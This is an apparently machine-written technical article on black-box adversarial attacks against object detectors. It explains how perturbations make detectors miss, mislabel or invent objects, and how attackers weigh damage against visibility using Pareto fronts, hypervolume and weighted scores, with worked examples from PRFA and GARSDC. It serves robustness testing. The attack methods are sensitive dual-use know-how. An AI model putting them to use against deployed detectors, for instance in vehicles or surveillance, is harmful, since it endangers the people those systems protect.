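# Multi-objective optimisation for adversarial attacks on object detectors

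## How object detectors work, fail and are attacked without access to their internals

An object detector is a computer-vision model that lists the objects in an image, giving each a name and a rectangle around it. Automated vehicles rely on detectors to find pedestrians and other cars, and video surveillance and medical imaging also use them. An adversarial attack on a detector is a deliberate change to an image's pixels that makes the detector's output wrong. Researchers call this change a perturbation and often want it to be too small for a person to notice.

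Changing one part of an image can cause a detector to make errors in a distant part. *Butterfly Effect Attack* (Doan, Yüksel and Cheng, 2022) added slight noise to only the left part of a street scene from KITTI, a public collection of images recorded from a moving car. YOLOv5, a widely used detector, then missed bicycles on the right, where no pixels had changed.

### What a detector returns

Most detectors score many more boxes than they report. Each candidate consists of four numbers for the position and size of a rectangle, a class such as "car" or "bicycle", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software drops every candidate whose confidence falls below a threshold. Several of the remaining boxes often surround the same object, so a step called non-maximum suppression removes duplicates. Within each class, it keeps the most confident box, deletes the others that overlap it by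 more than a set amount, and moves on to the next most confident box that has not been deleted. Both steps use cut-offs, which helps an attacker. If the confidence threshold is 0.5 and a bicycle scores 0.52, a perturbation that lowers the score by only 0.03 removes the bicycle from the output.

Studies of attacks mostly use detectors from three families. A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that might hold an object, then uses a second network to classify and adjust them. A one-stage detector such as SSD or the YOLO series predicts boxes and classes in a single pass, starting from a grid of positions or from preset template boxes ("anchors"). The third family uses the transformer, an architecture whose attention layers let any part of the image influence how the model interprets any other part. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and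 colleagues, 2020) introduced the first prominent member of this family, DETR. It outputs a fixed number of predictions, usually far more than there are objects in the image, and assigns the unused ones to a special "no object" class. Training pairs each real object with exactly one prediction, so the model learns not to report the same object twice and does not need non-maximum suppression.

The families overlap. DETR also works in a single pass, so *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) classes it as a one-stage detector. Duplicate removal no longer reliably distinguishes the families either. By default, the model in *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) outputs at most 300 detections without non-maximum suppression, while a second, slightly more accurate output keeps that step. An attack that works by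 confusing non-maximum suppression therefore has no such step to target in the default version.

### Counting the errors

Evaluators judge a predicted box by comparing it with a box that a person has drawn. They measure the match by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. IoU runs from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical ones. A prediction of the right class whose IoU with a real object reaches a chosen threshold, often 0.5, is a true positive. A prediction that matches no object is a false positive, and an object that no prediction matches is a false negative.

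Suppose an image contains two cars, each filling a box of 100 by 100 pixels, and the detector returns three boxes of the same size, all with the label "car":

| Predicted box | Confidence | IoU with nearest car | Result at IoU 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels to the right of car 1 | 0.9 | 8,000 / 12,000 = 0.67 | true positive |
| 40 pixels to the right of car 2 | 0.8 | 6,000 / 14,000 = 0.43 | false positive; car 2 is a false negative |
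| around a bush | 0.6 | 0 | false positive |

The second box counts as two errors, although a driver might think it good enough. Precision, the share of predictions that are right, is 1/3. Recall, the share of real objects found, is 1/2.

Average precision (AP) combines precision and recall into one number. The evaluator adds predictions in descending order of confidence, plots precision against recall as the list grows, and takes the area under the curve. Here the first box alone gives precision 1 at recall 0.5 and the other two add no recall, so the AP for cars is 0.5. If an attack pushes the first box further to the right, the AP is still 0.5 at 33 pixels, where the IoU is 0.504, but drops to zero at 34 pixels, where the IoU is 0.49. An attacker who watches only the AP would therefore see no progress before the 34th pixel.

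Mean average precision (mAP), the standard accuracy score of a detector, has more than one definition. Winter and colleagues average the AP over object classes and note that the IoU threshold is generally 0.5. In *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use the name only for an average over several IoU thresholds, which also rewards tighter boxes. An attack lowers the score under either definition, but a ten-point drop does not represent the same damage in both.

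### Four kinds of failure, and no single meaning of success

An attack can make a detector miss an object, change only the object's label, or shift or resize its box without changing the label. It can also make the detector report objects that do not exist. Some attacks create so many false detections that non-maximum suppression slows down, which matters in real-time systems. Many attacks do not target a particular kind of error and can produce any mixture of them.

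An attack on an image classifier, which gives one label to a whole picture, succeeds if the label changes. Detectors have no such simple test, so researchers define success in different ways. One mislabelling attack in the review by Winter and colleagues succeeds when the object has the attacker's chosen label in a box with an IoU above 0.3. A vanishing attack in the same review uses an IoU of 0.5 and a confidence threshold that varies by detector. Nguyen and colleagues describe another vanishing attack that succeeds only if every box in the image disappears. Because these criteria differ, the success rates in these papers cannot be compared with one another.

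How robust a detector appears depends on the attack's goal, even when the attack method and the detector stay the same. In *Out-of-the-box*, Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler (2025) ran an existing method, Square Attack, against a recent YOLO model on photographs in which the model found exactly one object, with the same limit on the size of the perturbation. The attack removed the detection in 27.7% of cases, changed its label in 5.4% and produced a spurious extra detection in 79.2%. The detector would therefore seem fragile if any change in output counted as a success, but fairly robust if only changed labels did.

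### How large is a perturbation?

Write the perturbation as a list δ of the changes to each pixel value. Three measures of its size, or norms, dominate the literature:

- L0 counts the pixels that changed at all.
- L2 is the Euclidean length, √(Σ δᵢ²): square every change, add the squares, take the root.
- L-infinity is the largest single change, max |δᵢ|.

The L0, L2 and L-infinity norms can rank the same two changes to an image differently. In a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 255, changing one pixel by 200 makes a visible dot. L0 is 1, and both L2 and L-infinity are 200. Changing all 10,000 pixels by 2 is probably invisible. L2 is still 200, since √(10,000 × 4) = 200, but L0 is 10,000 and L-infinity is 2.

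None of the three is a model of human vision, and Winter and colleagues doubt in particular that L-infinity tracks what people notice. They also found that authors use ε, the usual symbol for the limit, in different senses. In one attack, ε strictly limits the size of the final perturbation, but another attack, run with ε = 5, produced changes as large as 7.

### What the attacker can see

With white-box access, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture and its weights (the numbers set by training). The attacker can therefore compute gradients, which give the direction of change for each pixel that most increases the detector's error. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit images and see what the detector returns. Each submission is called a query. Queries take time, and a long run of odd images may expose the attacker. With grey-box access, the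 attacker knows part of the model, for instance its architecture but not its weights.

Black-box attacks differ in how much each query reveals. In a score-based attack, the attacker sees the detector's confidence values, and so can see that a perturbation has lowered the score for a bicycle from 0.9 to 0.7 even though the detector still lists it. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) uses such scores to choose the position, texture and size of a visible patch, which is enlarged only when progress stalls. The paper reports strong suppression of detections on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and substantial suppression on a transformer-based detector.

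Decision-based attacks, also known as hard-label attacks, use only the model's final output, which is a class name from a classifier or a set of labelled boxes without confidence scores from a detector. Without scores, the attacker can't tell whether a change that leaves the output the same has brought the model closer to an error. The Boundary Attack, from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), therefore starts with a perturbation large enough to make the model err, then shrinks it step by step while the error persists. Hard-label attacks don't always need many thousands of queries. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) gives a method for budgets under 1,000 queries, though for classifiers.

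A transfer attack avoids most of the queries to the target. The attacker builds a perturbation with full access to a substitute model, then tries it on the target, hoping that the two share a weakness. *GenAttack* (Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) notes, however, that the substitute matches the target imperfectly and that training a good substitute for a large model requires substantial resources.

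Testers run these attacks on detectors before deployment to learn how much disturbance a model tolerates and where it fails. Black-box tests are useful even to a developer who has the model's gradients, for two reasons. First, the same test runs unchanged on all three families of detector because it uses only inputs and outputs. Second, it avoids the problem of gradient masking, in which a defence makes a model look robust by making its gradients useless. Alzantot and colleagues cite an analysis in which seven of nine defences with claims of white-box robustness relied on this effect. When a black-box search finds no successful attack, however, the detector may be robust or the search may have been too short.

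### Searching without gradients

One approach is to estimate the gradient from queries, by raising and lowering each pixel value slightly and measuring how the score changes. Alzantot and colleagues calculate that, for a classifier that takes colour images of 299 by 299 pixels, a single step requires 536,406 queries, two for each of the 299 × 299 × 3 values. Practical methods reduce this number by sampling. The alternative is to improve the attack by trial and error, without gradients.

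Random search is the simplest version. Square Attack, which Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, developed for classifiers, starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each colour value shifted up or down by the full allowance ε. It then repeats a short loop:

1. Pick a square at a random position.
2. In each colour channel, shift the whole square to either +ε or −ε relative to the original image, at random.
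3. Query the model and compute the loss, here the score of the correct class minus the best score of any other class.
4. Keep the new square if the loss has fallen; otherwise discard it.

The loop ends when the model's output is wrong or the attacker runs out of queries. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, so coarse changes come first. A square covering 5% of a 224 × 224 pixel image has sides of about 50 pixels, which shrink to about 35 when its area is first halved. To use the method on a detector, the attacker replaces the loss with one computed from boxes and confidences.

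Square Attack can get stuck because it keeps a single candidate and accepts only improvements. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidates instead. In GenAttack, which also targets classifiers, the first generation consists of copies of the image with random noise inside the allowed L-infinity limit. The algorithm queries the model with each copy and computes its fitness, which is high when the model scores the attacker's chosen class well above all the others. Fitter candidates are more likely to become parents. Crossover builds a child by taking each pixel value from one of two parents, with a bias towards the fitter one, and mutation adds a little random noise to some of the values. The algorithm trims any change that exceeds the limit. The best candidate passes unchanged into the next generation, so the top fitness never falls. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs, GenAttack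 needed about 237 times fewer queries than an earlier attack that estimated gradients.

Differential evolution also keeps a population but makes children by arithmetic. To build one it takes a candidate a and adds a fraction of the difference between two others, b and c:

child = a + F × (b − c)

With F = 0.5, if a places a change at column 10 while b and c have columns 20 and 14, the child places it at column 13. The steps are large while the candidates are spread out and shrink as they converge, without any schedule. Each child then competes only with its own parent, which keeps the population varied. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, used this method to attack classifiers by changing one pixel. Each candidate was five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its colour. The attack evolved 400 candidates for up to 100 rounds,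 which took at most about 40,000 queries, and succeeded on 16% of the ImageNet test images.

All of these searches need a fitness or loss to compare candidates, which is harder to define for detectors. *ColorFD* (2026) applies differential evolution to detectors for aerial and satellite images, where one candidate encodes coloured patches for several targets at once. A single overall fitness does not show the state of each target, so two candidates can have similar totals when one nearly hides an aircraft and the other slightly lowers every score. *ColorFD* therefore also computes a fitness for each target from its highest remaining detection score, and uses it alongside the overall fitness.

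## Competing objectives and the Pareto-optimal set

An attacker who wants a detector to miss a bicycle usually also wants to keep the change to the image small. In multi-objective optimisation, each aim is expressed as a separate number, called an objective. The attacker looks for the perturbations with the best available trade-offs between these objectives.

### Dominance and the Pareto front

Let δ be a perturbation and Δ the set of perturbations that the attacker allows, for instance all those that keep every pixel value between 0 and 255. The members of Δ are the feasible perturbations. With m objectives, f₁ to fₘ, the problem is:

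minimise (f₁(δ), f₂(δ), …, fₘ(δ)) over all δ in Δ

An objective that the attacker wants to raise, such as the number of false detections, enters with a minus sign. Usually no single δ minimises every entry in the list, so the word "minimise" needs a definition that works for lists. The standard definition, which Liang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A Large-scale Multiple-objective Method for Black-box Attack against Object Detection*, apply to detectors, relies on dominance. Perturbation a dominates perturbation b if:

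- fᵢ(a) ≤ fᵢ(b) for every objective i, and
- fᵢ(a) < fᵢ(b) for at least one of them.

A feasible perturbation is Pareto-optimal if no other feasible perturbation dominates it. The Pareto-optimal set contains every perturbation that meets this condition, each stored as an array of pixel changes. Their objective values, plotted as points, form the Pareto front. Two quite different perturbations can have the same objective values and so share a point on the front.

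An invented example has only five feasible perturbations and two objectives, both minimised. The first is the perturbation's L2 size, in arbitrary units. The second is the overlap between the detector's original boxes and its new ones, which ranges from 1 if no box has moved to 0 if there is no overlap.

| Perturbation | L2 size | Remaining overlap | On the front? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (unchanged image) | 0 | 1.0 | yes |
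| B | 2 | 0.9 | yes |
| C | 4 | 0.4 | yes |
| D | 5 | 0.6 | no |
| E | 7 | 0.1 | yes |

C dominates D because it is smaller and does more damage. In each of the other nine pairs, one perturbation is smaller and the other does more damage, so neither dominates. The choice between A, B, C and E depends on how much visible change the attacker will accept for more damage, which the definition of dominance does not specify.

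### The objectives in use against detectors

Eight objectives cover most of what attackers try to achieve:

| Objective | How to compute it | The attacker wants it |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining overlap | average best IoU between each original box and the new boxes of its class | low |
| Confidence | average score of the original objects | low |
| True positives | correct boxes that remain | low |
| False positives | boxes that match no real object | high |
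| Perturbation size | usually the L2 norm | low |
| Changed pixels | the L0 norm, or a share of all pixels | low |
| Distance from the objects | strength of each change, multiplied by how far it lies from the nearest object | high |
| Effect on several models | a damage objective averaged over the models | as for that objective |

Doan and colleagues measure the remaining overlap. For each box that the detector drew on the original image, they find the new box of the same class with the highest IoU, then average these values. If the detector loses one of two cars and shifts its box for the other to an IoU of 0.67, the result is (0 + 0.67) / 2, or about 0.33. An object counts as 0 whether it vanishes or only changes its label. An invented object does not lower the average, because the calculation covers only the original boxes. A search that minimises overlap may still produce invented objects,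 but only as a side effect.

*Generating Minimalist Adversarial Perturbations to Test Object-Detection Models* (McIntyre-Garcia, Heymans and colleagues, 2024) uses confidence to measure damage, which is possible only in score-based attacks. Liang and colleagues aim for fewer true positives and more false positives. They replace both counts with differences between the class scores of the boxes, because whole numbers don't show partial progress.

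Liang and colleagues also limit the perturbation's size but do not minimise it. Under such a cap, a perturbation just inside the limit counts as no worse than another half its size, whereas any reduction is an improvement when size is an objective.

To compute their distance objective, Doan and colleagues give each pixel a value equal to its distance from the centre of the nearest original box, or a negative value if the pixel lies inside a box or within a small margin around it. They multiply this value by the strength of the change at that pixel, add up the results and divide by a pixel count. The division is meant to favour a few strong, distant changes over many faint ones near an object.

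For an attack on several detectors at once, Doan and colleagues average both the overlap and the distance score over the detectors. The size of the perturbation needs no averaging because every detector receives the same one. An average can hide a failure on one detector. A perturbation that leaves an overlap of 0 on one detector and 1 on another has the same average overlap as one that leaves 0.5 on both.

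In *Adversarial Example Generation using Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization*, Suzuki, Takeshita and Ono (2020) address a similar problem for a classifier given one picture at many angles. They minimise the average confidence in the correct class over the rotated copies and, as a separate objective, its standard deviation. For one picture of a frog, rotated to nine angles from −60 to 60 degrees, confidence in "frog" ranged from 20.9% to 99.5% on the clean image and never exceeded 5.9% on the perturbed one. An attacker targeting several detectors could likewise minimise the spread between models as a separate objective.

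Some attacks minimise how often a defence flags the altered image, rather than how much its pixels change. *Effective Universal Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks using a MOE Approach* (Baia, Di Bari and Poggioni, 2021) does this against a classifier, using Instagram-like filters that change many pixels visibly but look ordinary. The defence compares the model's predictions for the image and for a simplified copy, with fewer colours or some smoothing, and flags the image if they differ too much. It flagged fewer than 5% of the test images. The same objective would suit detectors, though the comparison would have to cover boxes as well as labels.

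### Which objectives really conflict

Two objectives conflict if no feasible perturbation is best on both. Otherwise, the Pareto front is a single point and there is no trade-off. Whether a conflict exists therefore depends on which perturbations the attacker allows as well as on the objectives.

**Damage and size** conflict in nearly every attack. *Attention-Guided Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Large-Scale Multiobjective Evolutionary Optimization* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2021) explains why for classifiers. Large changes mislead the model but people notice them, and changes too slight to notice are often too weak to mislead it. The conflict concerns only the most damaging perturbations of each size, so a larger perturbation can easily do less damage than a smaller one, as D does compared with C. The same reasoning applies to damage and the number of changed pixels.

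**Size and the number of changed pixels** can conflict only when the attack has to succeed, because otherwise the unchanged image minimises both. Suzuki and colleagues required the classifier's confidence in the correct class to fall below 20%, then minimised the number of changed pixels and the sum of the absolute changes (the L1 norm). On a 32 by 32 pixel image, they found trade-offs ranging from 15 changed pixels to more than 400. Wang and colleagues observe that a perturbation with a low L0 norm (few changed pixels) may also have an acceptable L2 norm, and they keep only one of the two as an objective.

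The attack on object detectors by McIntyre-Garcia and colleagues changed 60.8% fewer pixels on average than an earlier method that did not minimise noise. Its L2 size was 10.2% larger than the earlier method's for DETR on KITTI street scenes, but 30.9% smaller for Faster R-CNN. The experiment used only ten images, so this difference between the detectors may not hold more generally. Reporting both measures is still useful, because an attack can improve on one and get worse on the other.

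**Fewer true positives and more false positives** often go together, since a box that slides off its object removes a true positive and adds a false one. Liang and colleagues also note that when an attack suppresses one box, a slightly worse box nearby often becomes the new true positive, and that extra false detections can block this. When they added the false-positive aim to an existing attack, the mAP under attack fell from 0.31 to 0.27 on the GFL detector and from 0.31 to 0.28 on YOLOX. Since mAP reflects both kinds of error, these figures do not show whether true positives became fewer, but they do suggest that the two aims help each other more than they compete. The aims would conflict in an attack that lowers all confidence scores, because it would remove false detections along with correct ones.

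Overlap and confidence rarely conflict, but neither can replace the other. A box can keep a confidence of 0.9 while it moves halfway off a car. The confidence can also fall without changing the overlap, as long as it stays above the detector's threshold.

Distance and size conflict partly because the distance score rises with the strength of the noise as well as its distance from objects. Doubling every change in a perturbation doubles both its L2 size and its distance score, although no change has moved further from an object. Distance and damage conflict because remote pixels probably have less influence on a detection. How much less should depend on the detector's architecture, which makes this pair useful for comparing models.

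The objectives of damaging two detectors conflict only if the detectors have different weaknesses. If a perturbation made for one detector transfers well to the other, both objectives improve together, and giving each detector its own objective adds little.

Except where perturbations tie exactly, adding an objective never removes a perturbation from the Pareto-optimal set, and it often brings in new ones. Suppose the attacker adds distance as a third objective, and D's changes lie further from the objects than C's. C then no longer dominates D, and all five perturbations are Pareto-optimal. With enough objectives, even informative ones, hardly any candidate dominates another, so dominance is little help in choosing between them.

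### The unchanged image and the stepped front

When perturbation size is an objective, the unchanged image is always Pareto-optimal. Only the unchanged image has a perturbation size of 0, so no other candidate can dominate it, even though it is useless as an attack. Suzuki and colleagues note that it would stay on the edge of the front throughout a search, and they deliberately include it in the first population. Doan and colleagues also include it, alongside 100 random perturbations. This gives the search a fixed end point from which to explore small changes.

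The Pareto-optimal perturbations therefore include at least one failed attack, so counting them all overstates the number of successes. An attacker can prevent this by restricting Δ to perturbations that fool the model, as Suzuki and colleagues do with their 20% limit. This restriction excludes the unchanged image, provided that the model's original prediction was correct.

Fronts for detectors also tend to have steps, because a detection disappears all at once when its confidence falls below the threshold, which McIntyre-Garcia and colleagues set at 0.9. If an image contains four objects and the boxes don't move, the remaining overlap stays at 1.0 as the noise grows, drops to 0.75 when the first detection disappears, and stays there until the second does. Boxes also shift gradually, so real fronts have slopes as well as steps.

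On the flat part of a step, extra noise does not change the overlap. Suppose the example also contained a perturbation with size 3 and overlap 0.9. B dominates it because B is smaller and has the same overlap, but no perturbation is better on both objectives. *Biobjective optimization with M-convex functions* (2025) uses the standard term for such a perturbation, weakly Pareto-optimal. A method that discards a candidate only when another is better on every objective would keep this perturbation and its wasted noise.

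Flat stretches also leave a search without direction, unless it uses confidence as well as overlap.

### How good is an approximate front?

The five perturbations in the invented example are easy to compare, but a real image has far too many possible perturbations to compare them all. Liang and colleagues count more than two million values to choose for a single perturbation, and a black-box attack can make perhaps a few thousand queries. The search therefore returns the candidates that no other *tested* candidate dominates. Emmerich and Deutz (2018), in *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization*, describe the candidates in a population as search agents that "collectively approximate the Pareto front". The distance between this approximation and the true front is unknown, and Suzuki and colleagues state that nothing guarantees that their solutions are globally optimal.

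If a search finds A, B, D and E but never tries C, D will look Pareto-optimal even though C dominates it. The true front can only be as good for the attacker as the one found, or better, because each point found shows that a perturbation of that size can do that much damage.

To compare approximate fronts, researchers often use the hypervolume. *The Hypervolume Indicator* (2020) defines it, for objectives to be minimised, as the size of the region that a set of points dominates, up to a chosen reference point. With two objectives it is an area. The reference point should be worse than every point on the front, for instance a size of 8 and an overlap of 1.1 in the example. The area then divides into four vertical strips:

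| L2 size | Lowest overlap available | Height up to 1.1 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 1.0 (A) | 0.1 | 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 |
| 2 to 4 | 0.9 (B) | 0.2 | 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 |
| 4 to 7 | 0.4 (C) | 0.7 | 3 × 0.7 = 2.1 |
| 7 to 8 | 0.1 (E) | 1.0 | 1 × 1.0 = 1.0 |

The hypervolume is 3.7. D adds nothing to it because D's rectangle lies inside C's. A search that found D but missed C would score only 2.8. In general, the hypervolume grows when points move towards low size and low overlap, and when new points fill gaps in the front. A higher value means that the attack achieves better trade-offs and the detector is less robust.

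*Faster Computation of Expected Hypervolume Improvement* (2014) defines the contribution of a single point as the area lost when that point is removed. Of the four points on the front, C contributes 1.5, E 0.3, and A and B 0.2 each. C's contribution is by far the largest, which matches the impression from the table that it is a good compromise.

These numbers depend heavily on the reference point. If the limit on size moves from 8 to 16, the last strip grows from 1 to 9 units wide and the hypervolume rises to 11.7. E's contribution rises to 2.7, overtaking C's, although no perturbation has changed. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) sets the reference point by a common rule, adding a tenth of each objective's range to its worst value on the front. Here that gives 7 + 0.7 = 7.7 for size and 1.0 + 0.09 = 1.09 for overlap,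 close to the point (8, 1.1). Hypervolumes are comparable only if they use the same reference point and objective scales.

Hypervolume can be calculated without the true front, which makes it practical for attacks. When the true front is unavailable, researchers usually pool the results of all the algorithms being compared and take the reference point from the pooled front. The hypervolume then ranks the algorithms against one another, but all of them may still be far from the best possible attack. If A, B, C and E were only what a search had found, the true hypervolume would be at least 3.7 and at most 8.8, the area of the rectangle from the origin to the reference point.

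### Three ways to handle the conflict

An attack needs a rule for deciding which candidates to keep. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (Emmerich and Deutz, 2024) distinguishes the classical approach, which turns several objectives into one, from more recent techniques that look for a set of good trade-offs. An attacker taking the classical approach can either add the objectives up or fix or rank them.

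A **weighted sum** multiplies each objective by a weight and adds the results. In the example, let the score be w × size + overlap, where w sets how much one unit of size costs:

- A scores 1.0
- B scores 0.9 + 2w
- C scores 0.4 + 4w
- E scores 0.1 + 7w

The lowest score wins. A wins if the weight w is above 0.15, C if w is between 0.10 and 0.15, and E if w is below 0.10. B never wins, because it beats A only if w is below 0.05 and beats C only if w is above 0.25.

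On a plot of overlap against size, all points with the same weighted score lie on a straight line, so minimising the score means moving that line as far towards the origin as it can go while still touching a point. At size 2, the line from A to C has an overlap of 0.7, and B lies above it at 0.9. Any line moving towards the origin therefore passes B before it has passed both A and C. *ParetoChat* (2026) calls points that some weighted sum can select *supported* and points like B, which none can select, *unsupported*.

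*Biobjective optimization with M-convex functions* notes that in optimisation over discrete choices, the number of unsupported points may grow exponentially with the size of the problem. *Mapping locally nondominated curves in multiobjective topology optimization of compliance and volume* (2026) gives a condition under which the weighted sum can recover the whole front: the feasible points, together with everything worse than them, must form a convex region, one without dents. Detectors produce fronts with steps, which fail this condition.

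The argument assumes that the attacker finds the lowest score overall, but black-box searches often stop at a local optimum, a candidate that no nearby change improves. *Mapping locally nondominated curves* points out that a weighted sum can still reach dented parts of a front when this happens. With w = 0.12, for example, B scores 1.14, which is worse than A, C and E but better than D at 1.2. A search that got stuck after finding only B and D would return B, but the attacker would have found it by luck and could not have targeted it by choosing a weight.

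Weights are hard to choose even when the Pareto front is convex. Here, equal weights (w = 1) put more emphasis on size than on overlap and select A, the unchanged image, because size ranges from 0 to 7 and overlap only from 0.1 to 1. The weights have to correct for these different scales before they can reflect a preference between the objectives.

**Fixing or ranking objectives** avoids adding unlike quantities. In the constraint method, the attacker minimises one objective and sets limits on the others. Minimising the overlap with a size of at most 3 selects B, which no weighted sum can select. A limit of 5 selects C and a limit of 7 selects E. *Pseudoconvex Problems in Operational Decision Systems* (2026) describes this method as more robust than a weighted sum when the front has dents, but more computationally demanding. Mapping a whole front also takes a separate run for each limit.

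A priority order compares candidates on the most important objective first and uses the next one only to break ties. The result is A if size comes first and E if overlap comes first. *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation* (Bachtler, 2026) proves that the winner under a strict priority order is always a supported point and also a corner of the region that the feasible points span, so a strict order can never select B either. A priority order is more useful when combined with a target. For example, an attacker who first requires an overlap of at most 0.5 and then minimises the size gets C.

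**Searching for the whole front** postpones the choice of trade-off until after the search. An evolutionary algorithm can compare the candidates in its population by dominance and try to spread them along the front, so one run can return A, B, C and E together. Suzuki and colleagues see this as an advantage because a person can then look at the trade-offs for a particular image and pick the most balanced one. B is no harder to find for being unsupported, because the algorithm compares candidates directly and needs no weights. But the search has to spread its queries over the entire front, including the stretch near A where the detector hardly reacts, and an attacker who wants a single strong perturbation may have no use for most of the result.

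## Combining the objectives into one weighted score

Adding up the objectives suits an attacker who needs one effective perturbation and has few queries to find it. Many testers are in the same position. For example, a developer who wants to know whether a detector can miss a particular pedestrian needs only one altered image in which it does, and may not need a set of images with different trade-offs between damage and visibility.

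### The case for a single score

A single score ranks all candidates. Under dominance, many pairs have no winner, including nine of the ten pairs in the invented example with perturbations A to E, so the search needs another rule to decide which candidate to keep. With a weighted sum, the search can keep the candidate with the lower score after each query, unless the two tie.

Searching for the whole front at once is more valuable when the query budget is small. An attacker with 4,000 queries who wants 20 points on the front can use only 200 for each point if they run a separate search for each. A single search for all the points makes up part of this shortfall, because a change that improves one perturbation often improves its neighbours too.

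A single score also works with the simplest search methods. For example, an attacker can add a second objective to Square Attack by changing only its loss function.

If every weight is positive, a perturbation that minimises the weighted sum is also Pareto-optimal. Suppose δ has the lowest sum of all feasible perturbations. A perturbation that dominated δ would be no worse on any objective and better on at least one, so its sum would be even lower, which is impossible. No choice of weights selects unsupported Pareto-optimal points such as B, but an attacker who wants one good compromise can accept missing a few others. The proof assumes that the search finds the lowest sum, which a black-box search can't guarantee.

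Recent attacks still use a single score. In the patch attack that MohajerAnsari and colleagues published in 2026, the reward is the drop in the detector's highest confidence for the original class. A patch that lowers this confidence from 0.9 to 0.6 receives a reward of 0.3. The reward doesn't include patch size, because the attack tries a fixed series of sizes from smallest to largest. It accounts for visibility only if the attacker adds optional penalties for patches that look conspicuous or print badly.

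### Why suppressing the correct box is not enough

When an attack suppresses the correct box, the detector often outputs a slightly worse one nearby. *Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) traces this problem to non-maximum suppression, which no longer deletes the worse box once the attack has removed the better one.

In one example, a car fills a box of 100 by 100 pixels, and three candidate boxes of that size all have the label "car". The confidence threshold and the overlap limit for non-maximum suppression are both 0.5.

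| Candidate | IoU with the car | Confidence on the clean image | After an attack on P | After an attack that also raises R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, exactly on the car | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Q, 20 pixels to the right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| R, 45 pixels to the right | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| **Boxes in the output** | | P and R | Q | R |

On the clean image, non-maximum suppression removes Q because it overlaps P, but keeps R as a false positive because it lies far enough from P. If the attack suppresses only P, Q is kept and the detector still finds the car. If the attack also makes R more confident than Q, non-maximum suppression removes Q, because the IoU between Q and R is 0.6. R is then the only box left, and its IoU with the car is 0.38, so the car counts as missed. A false positive next to an object can therefore keep the detector from recovering that object.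 This cannot happen with DETR, which doesn't use non-maximum suppression.

The attack in *Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack*, PRFA for short, deals with replacement boxes by disturbing the whole neighbourhood of an object. It is a version of Square Attack with three changes:

1. It places squares only in areas where the detector has predicted objects.
2. It changes several squares per query, four at first and eventually one.
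3. It reverses the sign of the noise in half of each square, so that one half gets brighter in a colour channel where the other gets darker.

The reversal follows from an observation by Liang, Wu and colleagues that varying the noise within a box is more likely to make the detector split the region into several boxes. They tested PRFA on the first 100 validation images of MS-COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs with 80 classes of object. They allowed 4,000 queries per image and a maximum L-infinity norm of 0.05 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 of 255 levels. PRFA lowered the mAP of Faster R-CNN, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, from 0.51 to 0.21, while Square Attack lowered it to 0.28. The gap was smaller on YOLOv3, where PRFA reached 0.24 and Square Attack 0.25. On FCOS, a detector without preset template boxes, Square Attack did slightly better,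 reaching 0.21 against 0.23 for PRFA.

PRFA's score already combines two objectives, overlap and confidence. Each predicted box, paired with a real object of the same class, adds one of two amounts to the total:

- its IoU with the object, if its confidence is at least 0.9;
- λ × (its confidence − the best score of any other class), if its confidence is below 0.9.

The constant λ has to make overlap and confidence comparable at the point where the score switches from one to the other. If λ is poorly chosen, the search can reject perturbations that weaken the detection. Suppose a box has an IoU of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.91, so it adds 0.80 to the score. A perturbation lowers the confidence to 0.89, and the next class has a confidence of 0.01. With λ = 1, the box now adds 0.88, so the total goes up and the search rejects the perturbation. With λ = 0.5, the box adds 0.44 and the search keeps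 the perturbation.

### Two objectives with equal weights

PRFA's successor, GARSDC, adds false positives to the score. Liang and colleagues state the problem in multi-objective terms and replace the counts of true and false positives with two sums:

- T is the sum, over the true positives, of (score of the box's class − best other score). Lowering T brings each correct label closer to being overtaken.
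- F is the sum, over the false positives, of (best other score − score of the box's class). Lowering F makes each wrong label more secure.

The sums run over the boxes that the detector drew on the clean image. F therefore protects existing false positives, like R in the table, but does not directly reward false boxes in new places. If the clean image has no false positives, F is always zero and only one objective remains. New false boxes can still arise as a side effect, and Liang and colleagues saw many in their example images.

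The attack combines the two objectives into one score, w₁T + w₂F, with both weights set to 0.5. It compares the two perturbations in its population on this score and returns the better one. Even if it returned both, two points would be a poor approximation of a Pareto front.

Equal weights make a gain on a false box worth as much as the same gain on a real object. Suppose an image contains a car, which the detector finds, and a bush that it also labels "car":

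| Perturbation | Real car: "car" / best other | Bush: "car" / best other | T | F | 0.5T + 0.5F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.70 / 0.20 | 0.60 / 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.30 | 0.100 |
| X | 0.40 / 0.45 | 0.60 / 0.30 | −0.05 | −0.30 | −0.175 |
| Y | 0.60 / 0.30 | 0.95 / 0.02 | 0.30 | −0.93 | −0.315 |

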